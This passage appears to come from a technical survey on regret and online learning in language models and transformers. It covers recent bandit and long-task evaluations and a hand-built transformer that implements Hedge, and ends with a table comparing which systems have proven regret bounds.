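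Work from 2026 still finds flaws in how language models explore. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that a model's prior associations with the options bias its exploration. A biased prior does limited harm in a Bayesian mixture of predictors, which is updated on every expert's loss, but a bandit learner may never gather the evidence to correct it. *DORA Explorer* (2026) proposes a way to improve exploration without training and treats classical bandit algorithms as upper-bound references for language models.

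Researchers have also begun to test models on much longer and more realistic tasks, but they usually measure final performance instead of regret. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, long tasks with repeated feedback. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best final results. The stronger models kept their best solution so far, made focused changes and undid the ones that failed, while weaker ones more often kept exploring directions that the feedback had already ruled out. The stronger models seem to select competently, on tasks far harder than choosing between two columns of numbers. We can't infer low regret from these results, though, because an agent that can always return to its best solution faces an easier problem than one for which every bad round counts against the final score.

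The regret figures above come from models much weaker than those of late 2026. Current models might well handle the two sequences GPT-4 failed on, but that wouldn't show that they can handle all the others.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a language model agent eventually responds almost optimally to how the game is actually going if it updates its beliefs about its opponents in a Bayesian way and samples its strategy from those beliefs. The theorem does not cover how well the game would have gone if the agent had played differently from the start.

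### Transformers with a proven bound

A transformer *can* have a regret bound for every sequence. Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, choose the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it runs the weighted majority algorithm, a close relative of Hedge:

1. A vector that the transformer carries from round to round stores the logarithm of each expert's weight.
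2. The attention mechanism raises e to each stored number and divides by the total, as attention normally does. This recovers the experts' relative weights.
3. It averages the experts' predictions using those weights.
4. After the outcome, the transformer adds η to the stored number of every expert that was right.

Once the weights are rescaled, adding η for a right answer has the same effect as Hedge's penalty for a wrong one. So Hedge's regret bound holds on every sequence if we use the average as a probability forecast and choose the best η. The exact result requires attention that focuses perfectly on the right positions, but ordinary attention can get arbitrarily close over any fixed number of rounds.

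Training may not find these weights. Anand and colleagues also trained a small transformer that carried a similar vector. It had lower regret on synthetic sequences than the much larger DeepSeek-V3, which kept written notes between rounds, but the proof doesn't cover the trained network.

Park and colleagues come closer to a guarantee for training. They replace the usual training loss with the network's own regret on randomly generated sequences, and can emphasize the sequences where regret is highest. For a single simplified attention layer, they prove that the best possible weights make it implement *follow-the-regularized-leader*, a family of algorithms that includes Hedge and has regret of order √T on every sequence of bounded losses. Larger transformers trained this way did about as well as the standard algorithm on both sequences where GPT-4 did poorly, but the proof does not cover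 them. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the analysis to learners that choose probabilities over actions, but still for one layer.

| System | Close to the Bayesian optimum on its training mix | Low regret on tested sequences | Proven bound for every sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers trained on synthetic sources | Yes | Yes, at the lengths used in training | No |
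| GPT-4 | Unknown | Usually, with clear failures | No |
| One attention layer with the best weights for regret training | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| Two-layer transformer with hand-chosen weights | Not applicable | Follows from the proof | Yes |

A current language model can get the regret bound more easily by writing Hedge as a short program. The bound then applies to the model's decisions as long as the model gives the program the correct losses and follows its recommendations.
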